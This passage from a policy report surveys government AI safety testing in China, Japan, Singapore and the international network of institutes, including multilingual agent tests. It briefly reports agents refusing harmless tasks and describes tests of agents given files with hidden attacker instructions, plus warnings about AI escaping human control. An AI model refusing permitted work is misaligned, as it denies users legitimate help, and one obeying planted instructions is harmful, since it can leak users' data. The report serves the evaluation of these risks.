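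In a check of 1,000 questions, GLM-4.7 would be expected to get about 916 right, 16 more than the 900 it needs. DeepSeek-7B would be expected to get about 864 right and fail by 36. The random selection of questions matters little for DeepSeek-7B, but GLM-4.7 would fall below 900 in about 3% of such checks. GLM-4.7 would also have to pass both refusal tests.

This was an academic exercise, not the CAC's assessment. Three language models marked the answers, and their majority verdict matched that of legal experts on 98.8% of a sample of 249. Five of the 11 foreign models also reached 90%, and Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, higher than GLM-4.7. The Chinese models' advantage was largest on questions about the constitution and socialist values, while the two groups did about equally well on commercial violations.

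### Chinese work on frontier risks

Chinese officials now talk more about the risks that American and British testers study. In September 2026 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that self-improving systems could escape human control. Xi Jinping had spoken in July about the risk of losing control of AI, his first known mention of it. The experts in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* doubted that his remark showed concern about alignment as foreign specialists understand it.

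No Chinese agency has clear authority to test for these risks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules. Zhang said the rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses, and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

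Several other bodies run tests but lack the CAC's power to keep a product off the market. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". For 2026, it invited companies to register for tests in June and July and offered certificates to those it assessed.

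Another body under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the benchmark would cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard, which the same body helped draft, also has 31 risks in five categories, so the benchmark may mostly cover the same subjects.

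The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has done more on the most serious dangers. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in 2025 the lab published test results and a plan for managing frontier risks that it wrote with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Concordia AI also runs its own tests, and reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The nearest Chinese counterpart to the foreign institutes is the CnAISDA network. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government supported it mainly to take part in international discussions.

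Few results from this testing are public. Regulators and companies see the results of the launch assessment, and CAICT has made most of its reported results anonymous. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The companies had published their own safety results for only 31 of the models, and for nine of those by launch. They may have tested others privately. A user in China therefore knows that a public chatbot has passed the CAC's assessment, but usually not how it scored on any risk.

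### Japan and Singapore

The Japanese and Singaporean institutes can't block a product. Much of their published work helps companies and other testers check whether AI is reliable in local languages and in ordinary business use.

Singapore's approach starts with how people use a product. In November 2024 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together more than 50 people from nine countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. The participants worked in languages other than English because safeguards that hold in English may fail in other languages, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. For Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the Singaporean and South Korean AI safety institutes tested whether agents could do customer service and office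 work without revealing sensitive data.

In July 2026 the institute published advice on testing whole systems as well as the models inside them. For example, a bank's chatbot consists of a model, the bank's documents, filters and perhaps a tool that reads customers' accounts. A test of the model alone could miss a leak that happens only when the model has access to those accounts.

The clearest sign of more security work in 2026 is the Japanese institute's October report on how well Z.ai's GLM-5.3 writes exploits, but one report doesn't prove that the institute has changed its priorities.

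### The network and its tests

Ten members issued the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members disagree over whether to use "safety" or "security", and the new name avoids both words.

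The network's first two joint tests took place in November 2024 and February 2025, according to the AI Security Institute. In the second, Singapore led a test of two open-weight models using conversations in ten languages. The models behaved safely about 99% of the time in the best categories and did worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. The organisers also learned that people marking the answers should not see an AI judge's verdict first, because it might influence them.

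The third test, in 2025, was about agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber capability. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the Singapore-led work in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. They gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file readers. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but led the agent to a file containing an attacker's instructions, and others were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. For example, an agent might have to post a file's messages, one of which contained a password.

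| | Larger closed model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 46% | 23% |
| Lowest and highest by language | 33% and 57% | 14% and 35% |

These rates are far below those in the chat test, but not every failure was a harmful act. The markers also failed agents for refusing a harmless task, and sometimes for being unable to complete one. In English, agents couldn't carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A public safety official would want separate figures for harmful acts and for incompetence, because a more capable agent could complete more harmless tasks and also do more harm.

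The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but this advantage did not hold for both models or for every type of task. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance could move a rate by about eight points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

In the same test, AI judges disagreed with people on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one case they rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also found some tasks hard to mark, such as one where it was unclear whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

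### What countries share

Members contributed tasks, staff and ideas to the agent test.

| Country | Part in the agent test | Other published work |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Checked the English marking; tested models of different sizes | Data-leak test with Singapore |
| Canada | Helped to mark the results | Article on what evaluators should disclose |
| Australia | Checked the English marking; proposed extra measures | Account of the exercise from its industry department |
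| France | Supplied tasks; rewrote the judges' instructions | Article on what to test when resources are short |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks | – |

The network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and make results comparable. Methods like these are easy to share because they don't reveal a country's weaknesses or a company's secrets.

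Governments also share tests of models that anyone can obtain, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. This depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. China announced new export controls on AI in October 2026, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

Canada's institute argues for sharing a test's purpose and method while withholding weapons and cyber questions and the details of jailbreaks. Governments withhold more than that. The NSA's benchmark is secret, and a testing body can't lend an ally an unreleased model that a developer shared in confidence. The report on the agent test identifies its models only as A and B. Anonymity probably made it easier for the nine participants to agree on a text, but it also prevents companies from using the results to choose a safer agent.

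### What the national security label does to cooperation

A national security purpose can bring close allies together, as it did in the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, but it may make wider cooperation harder. The United States did not take part in the agent test, which the network published in July 2025, a month after the Commerce Department gave CAISI its narrower mandate. Either the mandate or a shortage of staff could explain the absence. The mandate did not end technical cooperation, since the United States was still a member a year later and the network's guide builds on one from NIST.

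Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab and leads a new Chinese standards group on AI safety, has called for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Rivals such as China and the United States can't do this for political content, because they want different answers. Repeating the Chinese government's position on a disputed island would help a chatbot pass in Beijing, but CAISI has counted similar answers against Chinese models. The two countries could accept each other's tests of whether attackers can hijack an agent, since both governments want agents to resist.

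In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that neither side agreed to slow development. An incident channel requires less trust than a shared test, because a government can warn that an agent is attacking foreign computers without revealing how it evaluates models. But each side has to know whom to contact. Asia Society lists at least eight American bodies and eight Chinese ones with a stake in the subject, and none is clearly in charge of testing.
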